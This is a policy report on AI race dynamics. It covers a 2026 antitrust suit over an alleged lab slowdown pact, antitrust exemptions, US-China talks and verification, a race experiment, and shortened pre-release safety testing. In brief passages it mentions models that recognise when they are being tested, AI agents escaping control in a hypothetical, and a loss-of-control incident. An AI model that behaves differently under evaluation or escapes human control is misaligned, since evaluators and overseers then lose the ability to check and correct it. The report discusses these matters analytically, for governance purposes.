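American courts may soon have to apply these rules to AI. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in the federal court for northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

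The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They argue that Amodei's September essay on pacing was the proposal, and that the favourable response from the other companies' leaders on the same day was the acceptance. They also cite the companies' statements about the law. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days after the essay, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this shows that the companies knew of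 the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

The same facts also have a more innocent reading. Someone can praise a rival's essay without promising to slow down, and companies can work together on safety without setting a common pace. A person who asks whether something is legal may simply want to obey the law. To win damages, the plaintiffs would also have to show harm, but Anthropic's development had reportedly sped up by November. They could get a court order against a threatened slowdown without having already lost money, but they would still have to prove an agreement.

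The suit does not depend on the companies' safety concerns being false. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argued that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that by 3 October the court had not certified a class, the step that would let the four plaintiffs sue on behalf of other subscribers.

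### The case that legal risk deters useful cooperation

A company may avoid a probably lawful agreement because misjudging the law would be so expensive. Suppose sharing tests with a rival would be worth $5 million to a developer, but its lawyers see a 1% chance of a case that would cost it $600 million. The expected cost is $6 million, so the developer refuses. The public also loses if the tests would have prevented an accident.

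Felstead returned to this problem in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). He conceded that courts would probably allow most safety cooperation, but argued that legal uncertainty alone could prevent it. Anthropic had asked regulators to clarify which kinds of cooperation were lawful. Felstead also suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests to public models because they feared attention from regulators. That is possible, but the companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from each other.

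The legal position had become less clear in December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines had included "safety zones", within which the agencies would normally presume an agreement lawful. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

Amodei and Altman seem to disagree about whether the companies need an exemption, but they may have had different activities in mind. Altman was talking about starting work that would give the public confidence in AI safety, and much of that work is probably lawful already. Amodei's plan also includes limits on the rate of progress, which carry far greater legal risk.

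### Guidance, safe harbours and exemptions

The smallest remedy is a business review letter. Companies describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department, which can reply that it does not currently intend to challenge the agreement. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. The agencies can act quickly if they want to. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days. But a letter covers only the conduct the companies described, and it does not stop customers from suing, so it would not have prevented a case like *Buist*.

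General guidance would help companies that have not made a request of their own. Felstead proposed that the agencies bring back the 2000 guidelines with a section on AI safety. The safety zones in those guidelines would be of little use to frontier developers. One covered companies with a combined market share of at most 20%, and another covered research with at least three independent alternatives. The agencies could instead promise in new guidance to apply the rule of reason to specified safety work, though the guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or a later administration.

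The present FTC might also be wary of writing such guidance. In June 2025 it allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy a competitor on the condition that Omnicom not coordinate advertising boycotts based on publishers' political views. Ferguson was concerned about the advertising industry's cooperation on "brand safety", which was meant to keep advertisements away from harmful content. This is quite different from AI safety, but the dispute helps explain why regulators may distrust the word "safety".

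A statutory safe harbour would give firmer protection, because it would bind the courts. The 1993 research law provides one for joint testing but not for agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggested amending it to allow a pause after the discovery of a specific danger, under a transparent, temporary and reviewable process. This would answer some of the critics' concerns, since companies could not use a short pause over one dangerous capability to freeze the market indefinitely. It would not cover the continuing limit on progress that Amodei wants.

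The most far-reaching option would be an exemption from antitrust law. Congress created one in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar law for the risks of frontier models. It would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" to prevent or reduce those risks, although the FTC and the Justice Department could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The wording seems to fit warnings and joint tests better than a promise to develop AI more slowly. Exemptions can also lapse, as the cybersecurity one did for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 because Congress had not renewed it.

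*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that earlier in 2026 the senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. By September Congress had enacted no exemption, as the plaintiffs in *Buist* pointed out. At a hearing that month Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law.

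Antitrust specialists also seem doubtful about an exemption. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of experts it had invited from across the political spectrum. The Chamber asked them whether an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. This expert also thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents regulators from accepting harm to competition in exchange for safety. If so, guidance could clarify what is already lawful but could not legalise a general slowdown.

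Industry experts could also write the rules under public supervision. The Brookings article gave the example of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry-led body that sets standards to prevent blackouts and answers to a federal regulator. Brookings receives money from Microsoft and IBM, although it says donors did not influence the article. Supervision would help with Karpf's objection to self-regulation, provided the regulator had enough expertise to reject industry proposals.

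### Has the law stopped a safety agreement?

No American court or regulator is publicly known to have blocked an agreement on AI safety, and no developer appears to have named one it abandoned on legal advice. Developers have shared information through the Frontier Model Forum and tested each other's models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held weeks of talks without an antitrust exemption. Antitrust law therefore cannot explain most of the missing cooperation. It also does not stop a company from testing its own models for longer or spending more on safety.

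It is hard to observe how much antitrust law deters cooperation, because companies have no reason to announce ideas they drop on legal advice. The law most plausibly deters a binding limit on the pace of development, which rivals could not sign without serious legal risk. Developers could learn more by sending the Justice Department a specific proposal, such as joint tests of unreleased models or a short pause after a failed test. A favourable answer would remove part of their reason for not cooperating, and a refusal would give Congress a concrete case to consider.

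## The view that only public authority can end the race, and why public bodies compete too

Some people think only public authority can end the race, because a law could slow every developer in a country at once without the private agreement between rivals that antitrust law makes risky. Amodei wants Congress to pass pacing rules. A government can fine a company that cheats, and voters can remove a government whose rules they dislike. But governments also compete, and one that restrains its own companies may fear losing to a country that does not.

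### Why firms ask for binding rules

Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. But rivalry has driven much of their progress, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI postponed its sale to continue its safety work. The companies' own proposals therefore depend on their rivals joining in and, to some extent, on regulation.

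A binding rule would help in both of the games described at the start, but a national law applies only within one country. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. If the players in the payoff tables are the United States and China instead of two firms, the incentives can be the same, but no higher authority can fine them. The UN Security Council can give binding orders, but either country can veto them.

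### How rivalry between states reaches firms

American politicians and companies often cite China as a reason to avoid domestic rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several examples. In 2024 a congressional commission proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The Trump administration promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said it was important to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. A company may believe this argument, or may use it to oppose a rule it would dislike anyway. Even Anthropic, which wants pacing, accepts part of the argument, and its *2028* (2026) describes what the US must do to stay ahead of China.

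Rendall and colleagues argued that racing is dangerous for the US itself, which might lose. The race might also cause a war, because AI shortens the time for military decisions and makes it harder to judge which side is stronger, and either country might lose control of its AI. They thought China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so the US could provoke the contest it fears by racing. But a government's intentions are hard to observe, and Chinese companies can put pressure on American ones whatever their government intends.

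This rivalry also affects firms through export controls. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and some supporters hope that a bigger lead will give American developers time for safety. If the best American model were nine months ahead of the best Chinese one, the US could require three months of extra testing and still be six months ahead. But the company that built the model might be only a few weeks ahead of another American company, and would fall behind if it alone did the extra testing. The US would therefore still need a domestic safety rule to use the lead that export controls can provide.

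They also encourage China to make its own chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own. He thought they were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

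Countries that are further behind in AI compete for investment. Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in 2026 that industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and the need for growth had moved the EU away from safety and towards competitiveness. Britain's government had promised to regulate AI but concentrated on attracting American investment. Subsidies also push governments towards competitiveness, because a government that has paid for an AI industry has a stake in its growth. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI from public and private sources.

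An invented example shows how this competition can weaken safety rules. Two countries each want a data centre that is worth 10 to whichever gets it. A safety rule is worth 3 to a country that has it, but the developer prefers a country without one. If both countries have the rule, each has an even chance of getting the data centre, so each expects 5 + 3 = 8. If neither has it, each expects 5. If only one country drops the rule, that country gets 10 and the other gets 3. Each country does better by dropping the rule whatever the other does, so both drop it and expect 5 instead of 8.

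The example exaggerates the pressure, since developers also choose sites for their electricity, land and skilled workers. A rule on selling AI is harder to escape than a rule on building it, because a company that trains its model abroad still has to follow EU law to sell it in the EU. Other countries can copy such rules, but Chatham House found that this had not yet happened with the EU's AI rules.

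### What international bodies can do

An international organisation can end the race only if its members give it the power and money to do so. The US and China, the two countries an AI agreement most needs to bind, are together responsible for about 42% of the UN's regular budget. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the US would leave 66 international bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a model for the UN's new panel on AI.

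No international body has the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. These are the main ones that work on AI:

| Body | Members | Powers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Assesses evidence | Published a preliminary report in July and a brief on loss of control in September |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN member states, with companies and civil society taking part | Discussion | Met in Geneva in July; next meets in New York in May 2027 |
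| OECD | About 40 mostly wealthy countries | Non-binding principles, data and policy advice | Hosts the Global Partnership on AI and collects companies' reports for the G7 process |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven large democracies and the EU | Voluntary code for developers of advanced AI | Relies on companies to report on themselves |
| Council of Europe AI convention | European and other states that choose to join | Legal duties for states that ratify it, with exceptions for national security and defence | The US, Britain and the EU signed in 2024; China has not |
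| Standards bodies ISO and IEC | National standards organisations | Voluntary standards, which laws and contracts can make compulsory | Offer a standard for managing AI within an organisation, published in 2023 |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 194 states, with companies taking part | Voluntary standards | Runs the yearly AI for Good summit |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the US, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China | Joint tests and shared methods | Dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 |

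Bodies without legal powers can still be useful. Governments and companies disagree about the facts, and the UN Scientific Panel on AI gives them all the same assessment. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) announced a brief on that summer's OpenAI incident. The panel found that stopping the agents that time did not ensure that people could keep control of more capable ones. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as company policy, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

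The UN's AI panel needs both independence and the support of governments, and these can conflict. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the US voting against.

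### Overlap and rivalry between the bodies

Some of these bodies do similar work. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit in Britain, both assess the evidence on the risks of advanced AI, although the panel also covers subjects such as economic development. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the report. The UN system also has several AI meetings. In one week of July 2026, the Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a forum on the information society all took place in Geneva, according to IISD, which reports on international negotiations.

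Governments sometimes reduce overlap between international bodies. In 2020 Canada, France and other countries launched the Global Partnership on AI, with a secretariat at the OECD. The OECD was already working on AI policy, and in 2024 the two combined their work. Their many shared members made this easier than it would be for two bodies favoured by rival powers.

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in 2004 for a group of overlapping institutions with no agreed hierarchy. In a regime complex, states can take an issue to whichever body suits them, a practice called forum shopping. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies such as ZTE and Dahua were proposing standards for facial recognition at the ITU. Many developing countries adopt ITU standards as policy, so success there could help Chinese companies sell their products. American companies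 have generally preferred bodies such as ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE, where governments have less control.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a new forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. The US has favoured smaller groups of partners, including Pax Silica, a coalition concerned with the supply of chips and other technology. According to Chatham House, Pax Silica's members cooperate more for economic advantage than because they share democratic values.

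States also compete over the UN's own role in AI governance. In late November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over American and EU objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. Russia wrote it, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that presented the vote as a challenge to the West.

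Overlap between forums has some advantages. If one is deadlocked, countries can make progress in another, and a small group can often act faster. The G7 launched its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published a code for developers that October. The code was voluntary, however, and China had no part in writing it.

### The US-China hotline

The US and China have made some progress through direct talks. Their leaders discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September, after a summit in Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments described these in almost the same words, but the White House called AI "super intelligence",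 Trump's preferred name for it.

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

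A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power station, China might think the US government had sent them. A quick warning could help avoid retaliation, but it would do little to change either country's incentive to race. The US government would also have to learn of the escape in time to give that warning. California's frontier AI law generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, which is far too slow.

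A crisis channel between governments helps only if the other side answers and believes what it hears. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Regular contact between the officials who run the channel could make such a refusal less likely in an AI emergency.

ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be closer to this report's definition of cooperation on safety, but Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

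In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This went further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). That same week, the US placed new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

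### Whether governance has to wait for a crisis

Chatham House argued that a lasting system of AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when inaction clearly does politicians more harm than coordination. The US has little reason to let an international agreement constrain its companies, since it can regulate them itself. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Many other countries depend on American or Chinese technology and care more about access to it than about strict rules. International bodies that work by consensus tend to settle on whatever their least willing members will accept.

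Regulators also have far fewer resources than the companies. Chatham House put the budget for implementing and enforcing the EU's AI Act at €1 billion, and cited an estimate that the largest cloud computing companies would invest $527 billion in 2026 alone. Governments that cannot test models themselves have to rely on developers for information, and without evidence they trust, they may not agree that there is a problem.

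History offers some support for this argument. The US and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, countries adopted a convention that requires governments to report such accidents quickly.

The best reply is that a crisis creates the will to act but not a workable plan. After Chernobyl, negotiators could build on guidelines for reporting nuclear accidents that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published in 1985. If governments have no tested way to inspect AI companies when a crisis comes, they may choose a hasty rule or none. The crisis might also make the race worse if countries blamed each other, and a severe enough loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to respond.

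IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the US use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. It also called for countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical means of verification. This work would be useful even if Chatham House is right about the timing.

The events of 2026 suggest that governments will take small steps without a catastrophe. The US and China agreed on their hotline about two months after OpenAI disclosed its incident, in which nobody was hurt. Diplomats were also discussing AI much more. In September, 128 delegations raised it in the General Assembly's main debate, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). But a hotline requires very little of each country, and the substantive and durable system Chatham House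 was discussing would require much more.

### Four designs

One central body could set rules for all of AI and settle disputes between countries. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares such a body with a looser collection of institutions. A central body would have more political influence, reduce forum shopping and spare small countries from sending experts to many different meetings. But it could take years to set up and might adapt too slowly as the technology changed. It would also have to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that many do. If it were badly designed, countries would have no other body to turn to.

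A coordinated group of bodies would be quicker to set up, because most of them already exist. The UN panel could assess the evidence, national AI institutes could develop the tests, and ISO and IEC could turn them into standards. The OECD could collect companies' reports. This would reduce duplication, but nobody would have the authority to make a powerful country follow the results.

A small club of states could adopt stricter rules. Amodei wants frontier developers in democratic countries to coordinate first. Democracies have considerable power over the supply of AI chips. American companies design most of the best ones, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a Dutch company supplies the most advanced machines for making them. The club could offer access to chips to those that follow its rules.

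The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that such a coalition would struggle with verification and legitimacy, since a biological weapon or an uncontrolled AI system could harm people in any country. Members would have little right to inspect companies outside the coalition, and excluded countries would have little reason to respect rules they did not help write. Amodei's plan does include a later attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The coalition might help by giving those governments a tested system to join, but they might also see it as an attempt to keep them behind.

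An inspection agency would check whether countries keep an agreement. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different approach, based partly on civil aviation. An international body would certify that a country regulates its AI developers properly, and members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from an uncertified country. Governments would still inspect their own companies, which should make the scheme easier for them to accept. The import ban would be much less effective against an economy as large as America's or China's.

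An inspection agency could be part of any of the other three designs, but there must first be an agreement for it to enforce. The US and China have not yet agreed on a limit or on how to check compliance with one. A small agreement between the two, with technical help from existing bodies, therefore looks more achievable than a new global regulator.

### What rival states could agree on and check

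Amodei listed four agreements that democracies might make with rival states, from the most feasible to the hardest, as Huamani and Chan reported. Each would require a different kind of verification:

| Agreement | What each side would need to check |
|---|---|
| Ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons | Whether publicly available models refuse such requests, and whether anyone is secretly using other models for the purpose |
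| Test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body | Whether the tests are rigorous, and whether the released model is the one that passed |
| Limit the speed at which AI develops improved versions of itself | How much AI contributes to research, and how quickly unreleased models are improving |
| Substantially slow or pause all AI development | How many advanced chips each side has and what it is using them for |

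A ban on dangerous uses is the easiest to accept because few governments would lose anything they openly want. Governments could test each other's public models, but secret military work would be much harder to find. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it.

Testing before release is easier to verify. Without taking a copy of a model, inspectors could record its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its files, and later compare it with the released model's fingerprint. This check would not cover models that a company or an army uses only internally.

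Enforcing a speed limit on AI development requires the most intrusive access. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers deliver eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's models are not necessarily improving eight times as fast, and a foreign government could not check even the code figure without the company's records. To measure progress, inspectors would probably have to see internal experiments and unreleased models, the kind of access that Chatham House says China cannot accept.

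A general slowdown would be the hardest to negotiate, but parts of it would be easier to check. Rendall and colleagues pointed out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Chips and electricity are easier to measure than AI itself. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of full speed, could use about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model in 100 days. Inspectors who knew the number of chips could calculate this maximum without seeing the model. They would still need to know whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers. Better training methods would also let a country make progress with fewer operations, so a slowdown agreement would have to lower its limit on operations over time.

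The more a country could gain by cheating, the more thorough the inspections must be. If it would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if caught, a 20% chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive. If cheating could bring lasting dominance worth 360, with the same penalty, the chance would have to be 90%. Amodei compared a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argued that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. If he is right, imperfect inspections might be enough for a modest speed limit. But governments that believe even a short lead could decide the contest for good are unlikely to trust any inspection system they could build soon.

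## Whether competition lowers safety in practice

Strict limits on AI development would be expensive and hard to agree on, and the case for them rests partly on the claim that competition makes developers less careful. Formal models show why that could happen, and evidence that it does comes from an experiment, past releases, expert opinion and studies of other industries.

### An AI race with human players

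In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han describe paying people they recruited online to take part in a simplified race. They put the participants in pairs, and each person played a company competing with the other for technological supremacy.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Choosing Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Each round paid both players 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the player who chose Unsafe got 2.4 units and the other got 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end of the race won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

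A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing their earnings. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers did not.

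The average race should last nine rounds. Over that length, two players who always play Safe earn 59 units each, while two who always play Unsafe can each expect about 61 units in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. However, a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and even in the 90% group it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. Players in every group therefore had a good reason to take some risks.

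### What the experiment found

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, which stops researchers from presenting a chance pattern as something they had expected. They predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would be related to how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Players in a third group, which the researchers added later with a maximum risk of 10%, chose it 64% of the time.

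In 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the clearest other pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. A rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607 in the main regression), enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. This estimate is for a player whose own last move was Safe and whose position in the race was average.

Being behind had a less consistent effect, because it depended on what the players had just done. The coefficients imply the following changes for a player who is one step further behind:

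| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 34% higher |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8% higher |
| Unsafe | Safe | 16% lower |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 19% lower |

The 34% increase is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Players who were behind and had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, less likely to choose it again. One possible reason is that Unsafe moves put people ahead, so a leader who has just chosen Unsafe may be someone who likes taking risks and will continue to take them whatever the score.

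The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence. "Drives" implies a cause, but Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found associations in an exploratory analysis. The copying result also depends on the statistical method. In the type of regression they had preregistered, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). That regression adjusts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, and these differences may explain part of the apparent copying.

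A more basic limitation is that every participant had a rival. Without a comparison group that developed the technology alone, the experiment cannot show whether competition made anyone less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments on contests, in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when more of the reward went to the winner. Those effects varied with the rules and the players.

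The setbacks also hurt only the players who had taken the risks. AI companies bear only part of the damage from their failures, which might make them more reckless than the players. But they might be more careful if their managers worry about the victims or what a court would do. The experiment is some evidence that people respond to others' risk-taking by taking risks themselves when the rules reward it, but weak evidence about how companies treat dangers to other people.

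### Bard and Bing

The best-known examples of rushed AI releases date from early 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's management responded with an internal "code red". On 6 February Google announced a chatbot called Bard, with an advertisement that showed it making a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine the next day. Users soon found that it could become hostile in long conversations, and Microsoft limited how long conversations could be.

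That April, Bloomberg reported that Google employees had urged the company not to release Bard, and that one had called the chatbot a pathological liar. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on AI governance, had overruled her team's assessment that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

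Competition almost certainly affected when Google released Bard, since the company's code red was a response to ChatGPT. It is harder to say how much safety Google gave up, because nobody knows when it would have released Bard without a rival or how much better the chatbot would have been by then.

### Reports of shorter tests at OpenAI

In 2024 OpenAI completed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in one week. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that some safety staff had felt pressure to meet a launch date in May. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. A member of the testing team agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough. The team had rehearsed, and OpenAI's leaders had agreed that if the results were alarming, they would launch an earlier model that the team had already tested. A spokesperson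 said that OpenAI had not cut corners and promised more time in future.

Both sides agree that the schedule was tight. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests a competitive motive, but the article does not show why OpenAI's leaders chose that date.

A broader accusation followed in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days, as Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised. The report relied on eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models externally, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient,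 partly by automating them. The testers could only infer why OpenAI gave them so little time.

The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) quoted critics who took this as a sign of a race to the bottom. The clause is unusually direct evidence that a rival's conduct could affect OpenAI's precautions, although it does not show that OpenAI has adjusted them for this reason.

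### What published testing times show

Developers and evaluators sometimes publish how long outside tests took. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected these figures with help from Anthropic's Claude and spot-checked them. They include the following:

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
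| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
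| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The time given to outside evaluators has not declined steadily. METR had more time with GPT-5 than with OpenAI's models of a year earlier, while the British institute had less time with Claude Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor. Most of these periods are shorter than the minimum of 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time.

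Some widely repeated percentages seem more precise but are not reliable. EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics* states that competition has shortened safety evaluations at major laboratories by 40–60% since 2023. It credits this figure to RAND, a research organisation, but identifies the analysis only in general terms. Its table gives reductions of 68–80% and attributes them to unnamed "public safety reports". Few developers published testing times before 2023, so it is unclear what baseline anyone could have used. Unless someone produces the underlying data, these figures are not usable as evidence.

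Tests can be short or shallow for reasons other than rivalry. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers had only days to test models, down from weeks, while American companies were racing to release them. But the testers also faced rising computing costs and limits on how often they could query a model, and some models had learned to recognise when they were being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said many of these difficulties arise because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

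### When companies took longer

Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 despite strong competitive pressure. Days before the planned release, senior safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people create biological weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025). Anthropic was also about to complete an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the testers offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, but Amodei told them to take more time because they would do a bad job if they rushed. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

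Amodei called Anthropic's delay of a few days "painful" because of the competition. The story is largely his own account, and it shows that a company can feel this pressure without giving in to it. But a few days is fairly easy to wait, and Anthropic would have faced a much harder choice if the staff had needed three months.

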